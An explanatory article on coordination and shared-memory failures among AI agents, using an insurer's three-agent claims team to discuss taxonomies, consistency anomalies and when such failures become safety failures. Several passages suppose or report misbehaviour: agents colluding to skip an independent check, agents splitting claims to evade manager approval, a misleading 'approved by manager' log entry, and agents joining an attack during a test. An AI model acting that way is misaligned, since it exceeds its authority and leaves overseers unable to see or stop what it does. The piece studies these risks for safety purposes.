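# Shared memory and coordination failures among AI agents as a safety question

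## AI agents that share tasks and memory

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) running inside software that lets it take actions and receive the results. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can each affect another's actions or information. These agents often divide a task and work from common records, such as files, databases or message boards. Records that several agents read and write are their shared memory.

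Dividing work this way creates a kind of fault that a single agent cannot have. Every agent may act correctly on the information it has, and the result may still be wrong because two agents had different versions of a record or understood the same entry differently. A coordination failure like this is a fault in how the agents' actions fit together, and it need not lie in any one agent. Many coordination failures only waste time and money. Whether one is also a safety problem depends on what the agents can do and whom the failure harms.

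### The agent loop and the context window

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts using its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's text into an action, such as a database query, and turns the outcome back into text for the model. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and often a place to store notes.

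Reid and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. A program that asks a model a fixed series of questions does not qualify because it cannot change its approach when a step fails. They use words like "plan" for outputs that would look like planning if a person had produced them, without claiming that the model has human-like understanding or intent.

At each step, a model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text in its context window. For an agent, that text includes its instructions, its task, and the results of its actions so far. The window has a limited length, and even within the limit an agent can lose track of important details or drift from its task as the text grows. Developers therefore let agents write notes to storage outside the window and read them back when needed.

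Developers can also run many copies of the same agent. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context and behaves as a separate agent. Two instances of one model share the same training, but neither has access to what the other has read since it started. If one instance reads a letter in which a customer withdraws a claim, another instance working on that claim will keep processing it unless it receives that information.

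### A claims team with one file

Suppose an insurer runs three agents. The intake agent reads what a claimant sends and opens a claim file. The assessment agent compares the file with the policy and decides how much, if anything, the insurer owes. The payment agent transfers the money. All three read and write the same file.

A claimant reports a burst pipe and asks for $4,000. The intake agent enters the policy number, the date, the amount claimed and some photographs. The assessment agent looks up the policy, finds that the claimant must pay the first $500 of any loss, and enters $3,500. The payment agent reads that figure, sends the money and marks the claim as paid. The insurer is the agents' principal, the person or organisation they act for.

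*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for one principal to deploy more than one agent. The parts of a task may have to run separately and at the same time, the whole task may be too complex for a single agent to manage, or the principal may want other agents to carry on if one fails. The insurer has a further reason to use three agents, familiar from human organisations: an agent that approves claims should not also be able to pay them.

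Reid and colleagues use the word "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. The claims team has five kinds.

- A message. The assessment agent asks the intake agent whether the claimant sent a plumber's report. The answer enters the assessment agent's context and nobody else's.
- A handoff, the passing of work together with the information it needs. The intake agent finishes with the claim and gives it to the assessment agent.
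- A common file. The payment agent acts differently because a figure in the claim file has changed, although no other agent has addressed it.
- A long-term memory service, which keeps notes across many claims and returns those that resemble the case at hand. In March the assessment agent stores a note that a certain repair firm's invoices are reliable. In September a new instance retrieves the note and skips a check.
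- A common list of tools. Each agent chooses its actions from a list with descriptions. If somebody replaces the tool that looks up repair prices, every agent that relies on it will work from different prices from then on.

The intake agent could hand off the claim as a written paragraph or as a form with set fields. Reid and colleagues give an example of such a form for a claims handoff, with fields for the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. An ordinary program can check a form for missing entries before the next agent starts.

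A written paragraph can leave out details that the agent receiving it needs. In one invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but omits the departure airport and ticket class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request had been a form with those fields empty, the agent would have stopped and asked.

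A form does not help when agents are linked without passing anything directly to each other. The agent that stored the note in March did not send it to anyone, and the insurer may have no list of the instances that have since read it.

### Shared memory and separate memories

*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for agents to store memory, borrowing from the design of computers with several processors. With shared memory, all agents use one pool, such as a document database. With distributed memory, each agent owns a local memory and sends selected updates to the others. If the claims team used distributed memory, each agent would keep its own copy of the claim, and the assessment agent would have to tell the payment agent that the sum is now $3,500.

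A single shared memory makes knowledge easy to reuse, but without coordination, agents overwrite each other's entries or read outdated information. Separate memories isolate agents from each other's mistakes and make it easier to add more agents, but the memories become inconsistent whenever an update goes missing. The payment agent, for example, might still have the old figure of $4,000 in its memory.

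According to Yu and colleagues, most real systems lie between these designs, with private working memory and a few shared documents. Their position paper offers no survey to support this claim, but the way agents work makes it plausible. The paper divides an agent's memory into layers, including a small, fast one for immediate reasoning and a large, slow one for lasting storage. An entry in the large store does not affect an agent until it is loaded into the small one. The payment agent therefore reasons from the copy of the claim file that entered its context window when it last read the file. That copy does not change if the assessment agent corrects the file a minute later, so even agents that share a single file have separate memories of what it says.

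### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on the agents' goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to act together in a way that achieves it. Having the same goal here means ranking all outcomes identically. Two agents that win or lose as a team meet this condition, but two that each want to win the same prize do not. In the claims team, suppose the payment agent's instructions assume that the sum in the file is the full loss. It reads $3,500, subtracts the claimant's $500 share a second time, and pays $3,000. The assessment agent's way of recording the sum and the payment agent's way of reading it are each reasonable, but they are incompatible.

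Hammond and colleagues produced a clash of this kind on purpose by giving two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on how drivers make way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned the American rule of moving to the right, and the other learned the Indian rule of moving to the left. A model that could interpret images described road scenes to both. The copies with extra training failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without it. The experiment shows that training each agent to follow its own rule better can make the pair much worse at coordinating. Because the conflict was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often deployed agents miscoordinate.

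Conflict requires agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly opposed interests that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Suppose the insurer scores the intake agent on how many claims it completes in an hour and the assessment agent on how few of its decisions are later overturned. The intake agent saves time by sending files with little evidence. The assessment agent sends them back for more, and each claim passes between them several times. Both agents score worse than they would have if the intake agent had sent full files at the start.

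A standard test of such situations is to have agents share a resource. In the GovSim benchmark, which Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of language models managed a fishing lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually secret and harmful to someone else. The insurer expects its payment agent to check each assessment independently. If the insurer rewards both agents for the number of claims they close, the assessment agent might start adding a certain phrase to the file, and the payment agent might start skipping its check whenever the phrase appears. The insurer would then pay unchecked claims.

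Collusion can arise without anyone planning it. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and they take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to each other at the customers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve, whereas greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. They reason that agents with the same goal have no motive to mislead each other, so if they can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. They allow exceptions where a decision must be very fast, or where communication would take too many resources or breach privacy. They also note that agents have to recognise when there is something to settle. For shared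 records, this seems harder than communicating. The payment agent that subtracts $500 twice could have asked the assessment agent what the figure meant, but nothing in the file suggested that it needed to.

### Risk factors

The same paper lists seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of these failures largely regardless of the agents' goals: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. The list is not meant to be complete, and the factors overlap. Four of them apply most directly to agents that share records.

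An information asymmetry exists when agents acting together have different information relevant to what they are doing. In the textbook case, the seller of a used car knows more about its condition than the buyer and has a motive to withhold that information. Agents on the same team lack that motive, but they can still have unequal information because they had too little space or time to pass everything on. In an insurance claim for a burst pipe, for example, the assessment agent has examined the photographs, while the payment agent has seen only a sum. Access to a shared file does not by itself remove this difference, because the payment agent may never open the photographs.

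Network effects are changes in a whole group that follow from small changes in its members or their connections. For example, errors can build up as information passes along a chain. Hammond and colleagues took 100 news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The size of the drop may not carry over to current systems, because both models are now old and a request for jokes is more likely to distort an article than a request for a faithful summary. But the same mechanism applies wherever agents work from one another's summaries and nobody returns to the original document.

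Destabilising dynamics arise when agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept changing their prices in response to each other in 2011, until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. In the claims team, such a loop could run through the memory service. The payment agent stores a note that claims with long lists of evidence tend to be doubtful and begins to return them. The assessment agent responds by demanding more evidence for every claim, which makes the lists longer.

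Emergent agency means that a group has capabilities or goals that none of its members has alone. The claims team is a mild example of emergent capability. The intake agent accepts documents from strangers but cannot approve anything, the assessment agent can approve a claim but cannot pay it, and the payment agent receives nothing from outside. Together they can make a bank transfer on the basis of a stranger's photograph. An insurer that tested each agent separately would not have seen this. Emergent goals are harder to test for, because an observer first has to decide what would count as a goal of the group. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *New Report*, its February 2025 announcement of the work by Hammond and colleagues, that most of the dynamics on the list had not yet appeared.

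### How common such systems are

The same announcement described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare". Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and suppliers of agents, and found that this was still largely true in industry as of mid-2026. Many organisations had several agents, but few had deliberately linked them, and the researchers had not yet seen one connect agents across different business functions through explicit protocols. Orchestrator products, in which one agent divides a task and assigns the parts to others, were already on the market. When firms passed customers' questions from a routing agent to a specialist, usually only one agent was active at a time and the specialist received the full conversation, which left little room for misunderstanding. A claims team like the one above is therefore plausible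 but not yet typical.

Reid and colleagues report two exceptions. Commercial coding tools already run several worker agents in parallel on parts of a programming task, and different employees' agents can interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase. The accidental interactions are harder to count because an organisation may not think of itself as having a multi-agent system. The evidence comes from conversations with a selection of firms, so it cannot be used to measure how common these exceptions are.

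Companies that develop AI run agents on a larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures about its own operations. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000.

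These are the company's own figures, and they count agents that run at the same time, whether or not they work together. Thirty thousand agents on separate jobs would be many single-agent systems, but complete separation seems unlikely because they all do research and engineering for one company, and a shared codebase is enough to link them. Anthropic evidently takes the possibility of such links seriously, since Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the company's monitoring as designed partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

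Members of the public can now use general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw without approval from an employer's risk department, and Reid and colleagues observe that these agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. If a claimant sends one to deal with the insurer, the claims team has a fourth member, which the insurer did not choose and cannot control.

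## When a coordination failure is a safety failure

Researchers studying failures in multi-agent systems have mostly asked whether the agents finished their task. A widely cited example is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues first published in 2025. They collected traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did, to work out why runs failed.

### Failures as unfinished tasks

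Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve its task's objectives. They started with about 200 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, on tasks such as writing software and solving mathematics problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. Expert annotators read them without a fixed list of categories and built one from the faults they found. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently to test whether they would apply the categories in the same way. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

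The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups.

- System design issues, which earlier versions call specification issues. An agent disobeys its task or its role, repeats steps, loses the conversation history, or does not know when to stop.
- Inter-agent misalignment. Agents restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift from the task, withhold information, ignore each other's input, or act against their own reasoning.
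- Task verification. The system stops too early, checks its result incompletely or not at all, or checks it incorrectly.

The share of failures in each group differs between versions of the work. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77% for design, 36.94% for misalignment and 21.30% for verification, but these figures come from the first 200 or so traces. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, and a language model labelled the larger set. The percentages may not hold for the newer data.

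They may also overstate how often agents misunderstand each other. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched the larger collection for cases in which one agent had failed to take account of what another knew or intended. They started with 423 traces labelled as inter-agent misalignment and set aside 258 because the "other agent" was only a program that ran code for a mathematics solver. They checked eight of the 258 closely, and all eight fitted that description. From 242 traces in other frameworks, they could extract only 39 clear cases. Many of the rest may still be real failures, but their traces either do not show that one agent misjudged another or allow a different explanation.

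*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a taxonomy of failures and compares failures with successes. It covers debates, in which agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had more than one round, and language models sorted the faults in these into six broad groups. Human annotators also described the errors in 200 of the failed debates before seeing the taxonomy, and 98.1% of those errors fitted one of the groups.

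For comparison, the researchers examined 500 debates that had ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The debates differed mainly in what happened after an error. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. Coordination errors appeared in 53% of failed debates and 14% of successful ones. In 60% of failed debates, the group kept to a wrong understanding of the question after a correction, compared with 8% of successful ones.

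Successful and failed debates differ in recovery partly by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer must have left something uncorrected. The researchers also used different instructions to label successes and failures, so they interpret only large gaps. Still, if most successful runs contain errors, a correct result is weak evidence that the agents worked together properly.

Pitre and colleagues note that their data does not fully cover agents that work together mainly through files and memory, as the claims team does. Their taxonomy and MAST both measure whether the final answer was right, but neither records who a wrong answer would have hurt.

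Research that does cover safety tends to treat it as a separate subject. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) drew on 27 papers about the limitations of agents and sorted the failures into six groups, according to the stage of an agent's work at which they occur. One group is coordination. Another is safety and security, which covers agents that carry out malicious instructions or act on unclear ones. This grouping is useful for an engineer looking for the fault. But if one agent overwrites another's warning and a patient therefore receives the wrong drug, the event would fall under coordination rather than safety.

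### Performance, integrity and safety

Sorting failures by what they damage gives three kinds.

- In a performance failure, the system does not complete its task, or it uses more time or money than the task needed.
- In an integrity failure, a shared record is false, someone has changed it without being entitled to, or nobody can trace it to its sources.
- In a safety failure, the system harms people or outside parties, or takes away the ability to see and stop what it does.

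An outside party is anyone other than the principal, such as a claimant or another company. The ability to see and stop the system belongs to whoever is responsible for it. For the claims team, that is the insurer's managers.

The same event can be more than one kind of failure. An integrity failure can also occur when every task succeeds, for example when an agent enters a wrong date in a file that nobody opens again.

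A reader might dispute two consequences of the definition of a safety failure. First, it excludes money the insurer itself loses, however large the sum, because the insurer chose to use the agents, profits from them and can switch them off, while a claimant can do none of these things. Second, it sets no minimum for harm. A one-day delay in paying a claimant $3,500 is a small harm but still counts, so anyone reporting a safety failure also needs to state its severity.

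Loss of control counts as a safety failure even before anyone is hurt. Reid and colleagues treat interactions between agents as a safety concern for a similar reason. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries and found that agent failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

### Five cases

Suppose two assessment agents look up the price of the same copper pipe. They get the same answer, and the insurer pays for the search twice. Duplicated research like this is only a performance failure. Expensive faults in deployed systems can also be only performance failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a catalogue of 63 documented incidents, including cases where agents used more text than planned, ran in endless loops, exhausted their budgets or retried a failed step without limit.

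A claim paid twice is harder to classify. Two instances of the payment agent open the same file while it is still marked unpaid. Each sends $3,500 and marks the claim paid. The insurer has lost $3,500, which is a performance failure. The file now shows one payment although the bank made two, which is an integrity failure. Since the loss falls on the insurer, there is no safety failure yet. There would be one if the insurer noticed a month later and took the money back without warning, leaving the claimant unable to pay rent.

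A patient files a medical claim asking the insurer to approve antibiotics, which the insurer's system will then order from a pharmacy. The intake agent adds a note to the file that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The assessment agent opened the file a moment earlier, so when it saves its version, it erases the note. This is a lost update, in which one agent's change silently overwrites another's. It is immediately an integrity failure, because the file is no longer reliable. It becomes a safety failure if the patient receives penicillin and has a reaction. Until then, the missing note is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm.

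The same overwriting could have deleted a spare telephone number and hurt nobody. Whether a fault is a safety matter therefore depends on what somebody was going to do with the lost information, as well as on how the fault happened.

The fourth case is a false entry in the log that supervisors read. The insurer requires a manager to approve every payment over $10,000, and the managers use a log to confirm this. The assessment agent marks a $12,000 claim as "approved", meaning that the policy covers it. The payment agent takes this to mean that a manager has approved the claim, so it sends the money and writes "approved by manager" in the log.

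The claim was valid and the amount was correct, so a test of the final result would count this run as a success. But the log entry is false, and the managers cannot see that a payment skipped their review. The integrity failure is also a safety failure, although no claimant has lost anything. A single entry hides only one payment, but if the agents misread the word the same way every time, the managers have lost control of all large payments while the log shows that they still have it.

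Finally, agents can work together well on something that nobody sanctioned, and better coordination would make this problem worse. The three agents might find that claims under $10,000 close faster and begin to split larger claims in two. The intake agent opens two files, the assessment agent values each half, and the payment agent pays both. The agents have coordinated successfully, but this is still a safety failure because they are making decisions reserved for managers. OpenAI's agents did something far more serious in July 2026, when hundreds of them joined an attack on another company during a test. Reid and colleagues include this type of problem among their concerns, describing it as collective capabilities that no single agent has and no principal approved.

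### The argument

The claim that coordination can be a matter of safety rests on four premises.

1. Agents act on the shared record without checking it against the world.
2. Some of their acts cannot be undone.
3. Faults between agents often raise no error.
4. Supervisors rely on the same record as the agents.

Therefore, some coordination failures are safety failures that task scores miss.

The allergy note shows how the premises work together. The assessment agent does not ask the patient about allergies, because the file is supposed to list them. Once the patient has swallowed the medicine, nobody can take it back. Saving the file produced no error message, so no program stopped the order. A nurse who reviews the order reads the same file and finds nothing wrong. The run would also pass a test of whether the system approved the right treatment for the information in the file.

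The conclusion requires only that all four premises hold in some systems where the agents' acts can hurt somebody. It also depends on what a task score includes. A test that counted allergic reactions would detect this failure. Scores like those behind MAST compare the result with the task's objectives, so they detect harm only if the people who wrote the objectives thought of it.

People often go on to claim that such systems need explicit layers of software for coordination and control. The coordination layer would settle which agent does what and which version of the record it uses. The control layer would settle what agents may do, record what they do, and let people stop or undo it. Even if the lost allergy note is a safety failure, it doesn't follow that the insurer needs these layers. That claim requires evidence that the layers prevent such failures, and do so better than the alternatives.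 The insurer could instead use better models or fewer agents, or have a person make every decision that might hurt someone.

### How well the premises hold

There is some direct evidence that agents accept what earlier agents have written. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident figure without checking that the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a test in which agents received requests that lacked necessary details. The agents tended to invent plausible values when they could have asked for the missing details.

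Agents that act on a shared record without rechecking it are doing what people do. A payments clerk does not phone the plumber to confirm an invoice before paying it, and an insurer could not operate if every employee rechecked every fact. Trusting the record is not a defect in itself, because the purpose of a record is to let people rely on it. But the more agents rely on the record, the more its quality matters, including whether an entry that was correct when an agent read it is still correct when the agent acts.

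Some acts cannot be undone, such as giving someone medicine or sending a patient's file to the wrong person, who cannot then forget it. Designers can make many other acts reversible. If an insurer holds each payment for a day, a clerk can delete a duplicate before the money goes out. But the delay slows the process down, and speed is one reason for using agents. A claimant with a flooded kitchen may need the money that day.

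*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers inserted faults into messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Most of the resulting failures produced an immediate signal that something had gone wrong, but 21% did not. That figure does not measure how harmful the silent failures would have been, and because researchers chose the faults, the rate may be different in ordinary use.

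The same experiment suggests that a team's structure affects how much damage a bad message does. When messages contained faults, teams whose agents could communicate as equals still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged as a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. The equal teams did better because the correct evidence could reach them by another path. The claims team is a chain, so if the intake agent gets the sum wrong, the payment agent has no other source for it.

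The rate of silent faults also depends on the kind of work. Reid and colleagues point out that software development is unusually favourable to agents because programs can test the output and errors appear quickly. In law, a qualified person has to judge whether the work is right. In insurance, a program can check whether a claim exceeds the policy limit, but not whether the photographs show a burst pipe or a leak that the owner ignored for years.

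The premise about supervisors describes a choice that an organisation can change. An insurer's managers could compare the claim file with the bank's own statement, which the agents cannot edit. Anthropic screens each action, which also gives its staff information beyond what the agents write. Such checks can catch a payment to a forbidden account, but they help less when each action looks normal on its own. Both halves of a divided claim are below the $10,000 limit, so checking one payment at a time gives no grounds to block either.

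All four premises can therefore be true of a real system, but none has to be. The conclusion is less likely to apply to an insurer that delays payments and checks them against independent records.

### Is this ordinary software reliability?

A database engineer might object that these problems are old and that calling them AI safety only makes them sound more dramatic. Two programs changing the same record at the same time is a standard problem in computing. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers were studying communication and coordination between agents decades before language models existed, and they find that the recent failures are consistent with that older theory.

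The objection is largely correct that the problem is not new. Preventing the claim from being paid twice requires no new science. If the first payment agent locks the file while it works, the second has to wait and will then find the claim marked as paid. The objection is useful because it directs engineers to methods that already work.

A coordination failure can be a safety problem as well as a reliability problem, like brakes that sometimes fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* draws on earlier research showing that accidents can result from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed. Checking components one at a time therefore cannot replace checking the whole system. For example, the allergy note is lost only when two agents write to the file at nearly the same time, so the insurer could test each agent alone for years without seeing the failure.

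Faults also arise differently among these agents than in ordinary programs, which exchange data in formats that engineers have defined in advance. As Albayaydh and colleagues note, agents based on language models often receive their roles in ordinary language and communicate by conventions that nobody has formally checked. A database can detect that two agents have changed the same field, but not that one uses "approved" for a valid claim and the other for a manager's consent. Fixed fields with exact definitions would reduce this problem, but the insurer would lose some of the flexibility for which it chose language models.

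### Will better models remove the problem?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models improve, and some of the evidence for coordination failures comes from weak models. The MAST traces include runs with GPT-4o and CodeLlama, which are now old. Pitre and colleagues used openly available models, some of them small. Current models would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, so the percentages in these studies are a poor guide to the systems companies are building now.

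Some coordination failures do not seem to come from a lack of problem-solving ability. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents each held private information about a shared problem and had to solve it by conversation. A single agent could solve every problem alone, but the pairs did worse than the best that one agent could achieve. The paper traces the loss to four parts of the conversation, which it calls grounding (establishing common facts), querying (asking for missing facts), integration (combining what the agents have) and re-derivation (working through the problem again). Some agents invented facts that neither had stated.

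This result shows that an agent that does a task well alone may not do it well with a partner. But the paper also reports that a simple fix helped, and treats this as evidence that the trouble lay in the conversation, since such a small change could not have repaired weak reasoning. If a small change can recover much of the loss, developers may solve this part of the problem soon, even without better models.

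Better models might also use their knowledge of other agents more effectively. Ishfaq and Melo cite research in which leading models could report what a partner believed but failed all of the hardest tests that required them to act on it. Training could plausibly close such a gap. Ishfaq and Melo tried to use MAST failures for training, but an error in the set-up left the model practically unchanged, so their attempt does not show whether training can help.

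Greater intelligence helps an agent least when it lacks the information it needs. If the assessment agent corrects the sum after the payment agent has read the file, the payment agent will send the old amount unless it reads the file again, however well it reasons. A better model might learn to reread the file before every payment, which would reduce the risk, but the file could still change between the reading and the transfer. To prevent that, something outside the agent has to lock the file or reject a payment based on an old version.

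Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success every time. Safety depends mainly on reliability. If an insurer's model improves from one mistake in 100 claims to one in 10,000, the insurer may remove the human check and process many more claims, so the number of harmful mistakes could fall or rise. Some experiments have also found that teams of models are less aligned with human intentions than their individual members, so improving each agent may not improve the team as much.

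### Would fewer agents be better?

If the faults occur between agents, the simplest remedy is to use fewer agents. Comparisons at equal cost suggest that teams are often not much better than single agents, so this may sacrifice little performance.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five team designs on questions whose answers require several facts from different places. In some designs the agents worked in sequence or debated, and in others they worked in parallel on roles or parts of the task. The researchers used models from three families, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini, and gave the single agent and each team the same budget of thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while it works on an answer. With equal budgets, the single agent did as well as the teams or better.

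This matters because a team of five agents normally generates much more text than one agent. If the team scores higher, the extra text may be the cause, and one agent with five times the budget might have done just as well. The paper concludes that many reported advantages of teams come from additional computation and from how much context the models can use. With the same budget as a single agent, a team could plausibly do worse, because it uses part of that budget on messages and because an agent that reads a colleague's summary has less information than one that reads the original document.

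Ishfaq and Melo reach a similar view from earlier studies. In one, a simple program without agents achieved some of the best results among openly available systems on a test of software repairs, and it cost less. Another found that taking several attempts from one model and selecting the best often matched or beat a team with the same budget. Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a debate from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents retrieve evidence reduced them from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine facts from several sources. An insurer spending money on accuracy therefore seems likely to gain more from access to better evidence than from more agents.

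The single agent's advantage disappeared when the model used its context poorly enough. An insurance claim for a burnt factory may contain thousands of pages, and one agent may lose track of details that several agents with smaller shares would keep. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so they do not measure what happens when agents work for days, change records and pay people.

There are also reasons other than accuracy to divide work. The insurer separated assessment from payment so that no agent could both approve a claim and pay it. A single agent that did both might calculate the right sum more often, but a forged invoice that deceived it would lead directly to a transfer. The three-agent team gives some protection against this only if the payment agent checks the claim independently. If it merely copies the assessment agent's figure, the insurer takes on the risks of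 a team without gaining that protection, and the objection succeeds.

Using a single agent per claim does not avoid shared memory either. If the insurer handles 500 claims at once, the 500 instances may still share notes about repair firms, and a false note from one can affect the others. The insurer could remove the shared notes, but each instance would then start without anything learned from earlier claims.

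The case for using fewer agents is strongest as an objection to the inference that teams need extra layers. If one agent can do the job at the same cost and no rule requires a separation of powers, using one agent avoids the handoffs and the software to manage them. The case is weaker as an objection to the claim that coordination failures can be safety failures, because that claim is about the multi-agent systems people do build. In some of these, a claimant's own agent joins the process, and the insurer cannot reduce the number of agents to one.

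## Consistency: agents acting on out-of-date records

Agents that share a record work from the copies they last read, and another agent can change the record before they act. Consistency is a guarantee about which version of a record an agent sees and acts on. Yu and colleagues call it the most pressing open problem for agents' shared memory. They say a full guarantee must specify when one agent's changes become visible to the others, in what order, and how an agent should handle conflicting or out-of-date records. In March 2026, they wrote that nobody had formally defined this for agents. Three months later, a preprint proposed definitions for agents that use a single shared store.

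### Read, generate, write

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) treats an agent's work on shared memory as a series of three-phase operations.

1. Read. The agent copies the entries it needs, along with the list of tools available at that moment.
2. Generate. The model works out what to write and which tools to call.
3. Write. The system saves all the agent's changes to the shared store at once.

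Reading and writing a record take milliseconds, while generation takes seconds to minutes. If nothing protects the record during generation, lost updates and stale reads can occur.

Suppose the claimant with the burst pipe tells the insurer that she has changed banks. The assessment agent is already working on her claim.

| Time | Event | Account in the file | Sum in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The assessment agent reads the file and starts work | Old | Blank |
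| 10:00:12 | The intake agent saves the new account number | New | Blank |
| 10:00:30 | The assessment agent saves its copy of the file with the sum added | Old | $3,500 |

This is a lost update. The assessment agent was not trying to change the account number, but it saved the whole file, so its out-of-date copy of the number replaced the new one without an error message.

Now suppose the insurer has recovered the new account number, and the assessment agent discovers that the $500 deduction does not apply to burst pipes.

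| Time | Event | Sum in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:00 | The payment agent reads the file and starts preparing the transfer | $3,500 |
| 10:05:10 | The assessment agent corrects the sum | $4,000 |
| 10:05:30 | The payment agent sends $3,500 and marks the claim as paid | $4,000 |

A stale read occurs when an agent acts on a value that has changed since the agent read it. For example, an agent reads in a claim file that an insurer owes $3,500, the amount is then corrected to $4,000, and the agent pays $3,500. The file shows the correct amount owed, but the claimant is $500 short. A manager who opens the file will see a $4,000 claim marked as paid.

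The insurer could avoid losing the account number by having each agent save only the fields it has changed. That would not help with the payment, because the payment agent never tried to change the sum.

### Why slow generation matters

A longer generation phase raises the risk that the record changes in the meantime. In a simple model, changes to a record arrive independently and at random, at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that no change arrives during a generation phase of g seconds is then e^(−λg), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λg).

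If a record changes once a minute on average and an agent that has read it takes 30 seconds to generate its output, the chance that the record has changed before the agent writes is about 39%. For a database transaction that takes 10 milliseconds, the chance is about 0.02%. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

Most claim files change much less often. At one change an hour, the chance that a file changes during a 30-second operation is about 0.8%. The real figure could be higher because claimants are most likely to send corrections soon after filing, when the agents are also working on the claim.

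Faster models would shorten each generation, but developers also give agents longer tasks. If a shared file changes at random times, once an hour on average, an agent that reads it once and then works for an hour has a 63% chance of finishing with an outdated copy.

### Five anomalies

Khan lists five anomalies, or ways in which operations that overlap can produce a wrong result.

- Stale generation: the payment agent reads a sum of $3,500, the assessment agent changes it to $4,000, and the payment agent then sends $3,500.
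- Phantom tool: the assessment agent decides to look up a repair price, but somebody removes the price tool before the agent calls it.
- Causal cascade: the insurer cancels an assessment, but a payment approval based on that assessment stays in force.
- Tool-effect reordering: the payment agent asks the bank to replace the claimant's account number and then to send the money, but the transfer goes through first.
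- Split view: the insurer keeps two copies of the claim file on different servers, and the assessment agent reads $4,000 from one while the payment agent reads $3,500 from the other.

Under the formal definition, stale generation occurs when one agent reads an entry, another agent then writes a different value to that entry, and the first agent writes its own results afterward. A lost update can occur without this pattern, since an agent can overwrite an entry it has never read.

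Four of these anomalies closely resemble problems in database theory, and the phantom tool resembles a problem in research on programs whose permissions are revoked. Khan gives three reasons why database theory does not directly cover agents.

First, an agent's generation phase may last minutes and has no upper limit. Database theory assumes that a transaction can protect what it has read, with a lock or a fixed snapshot, for a short and limited time.

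The list of tools available to an agent can also change while it works. An ordinary database program has its operations written into its code, so standard theory does not cover the case where a tool becomes unavailable after an agent plans to use it but before it acts.

Databases recover from conflicts by undoing changes, but an agent may already have sent an email or a payment, which the database cannot take back.

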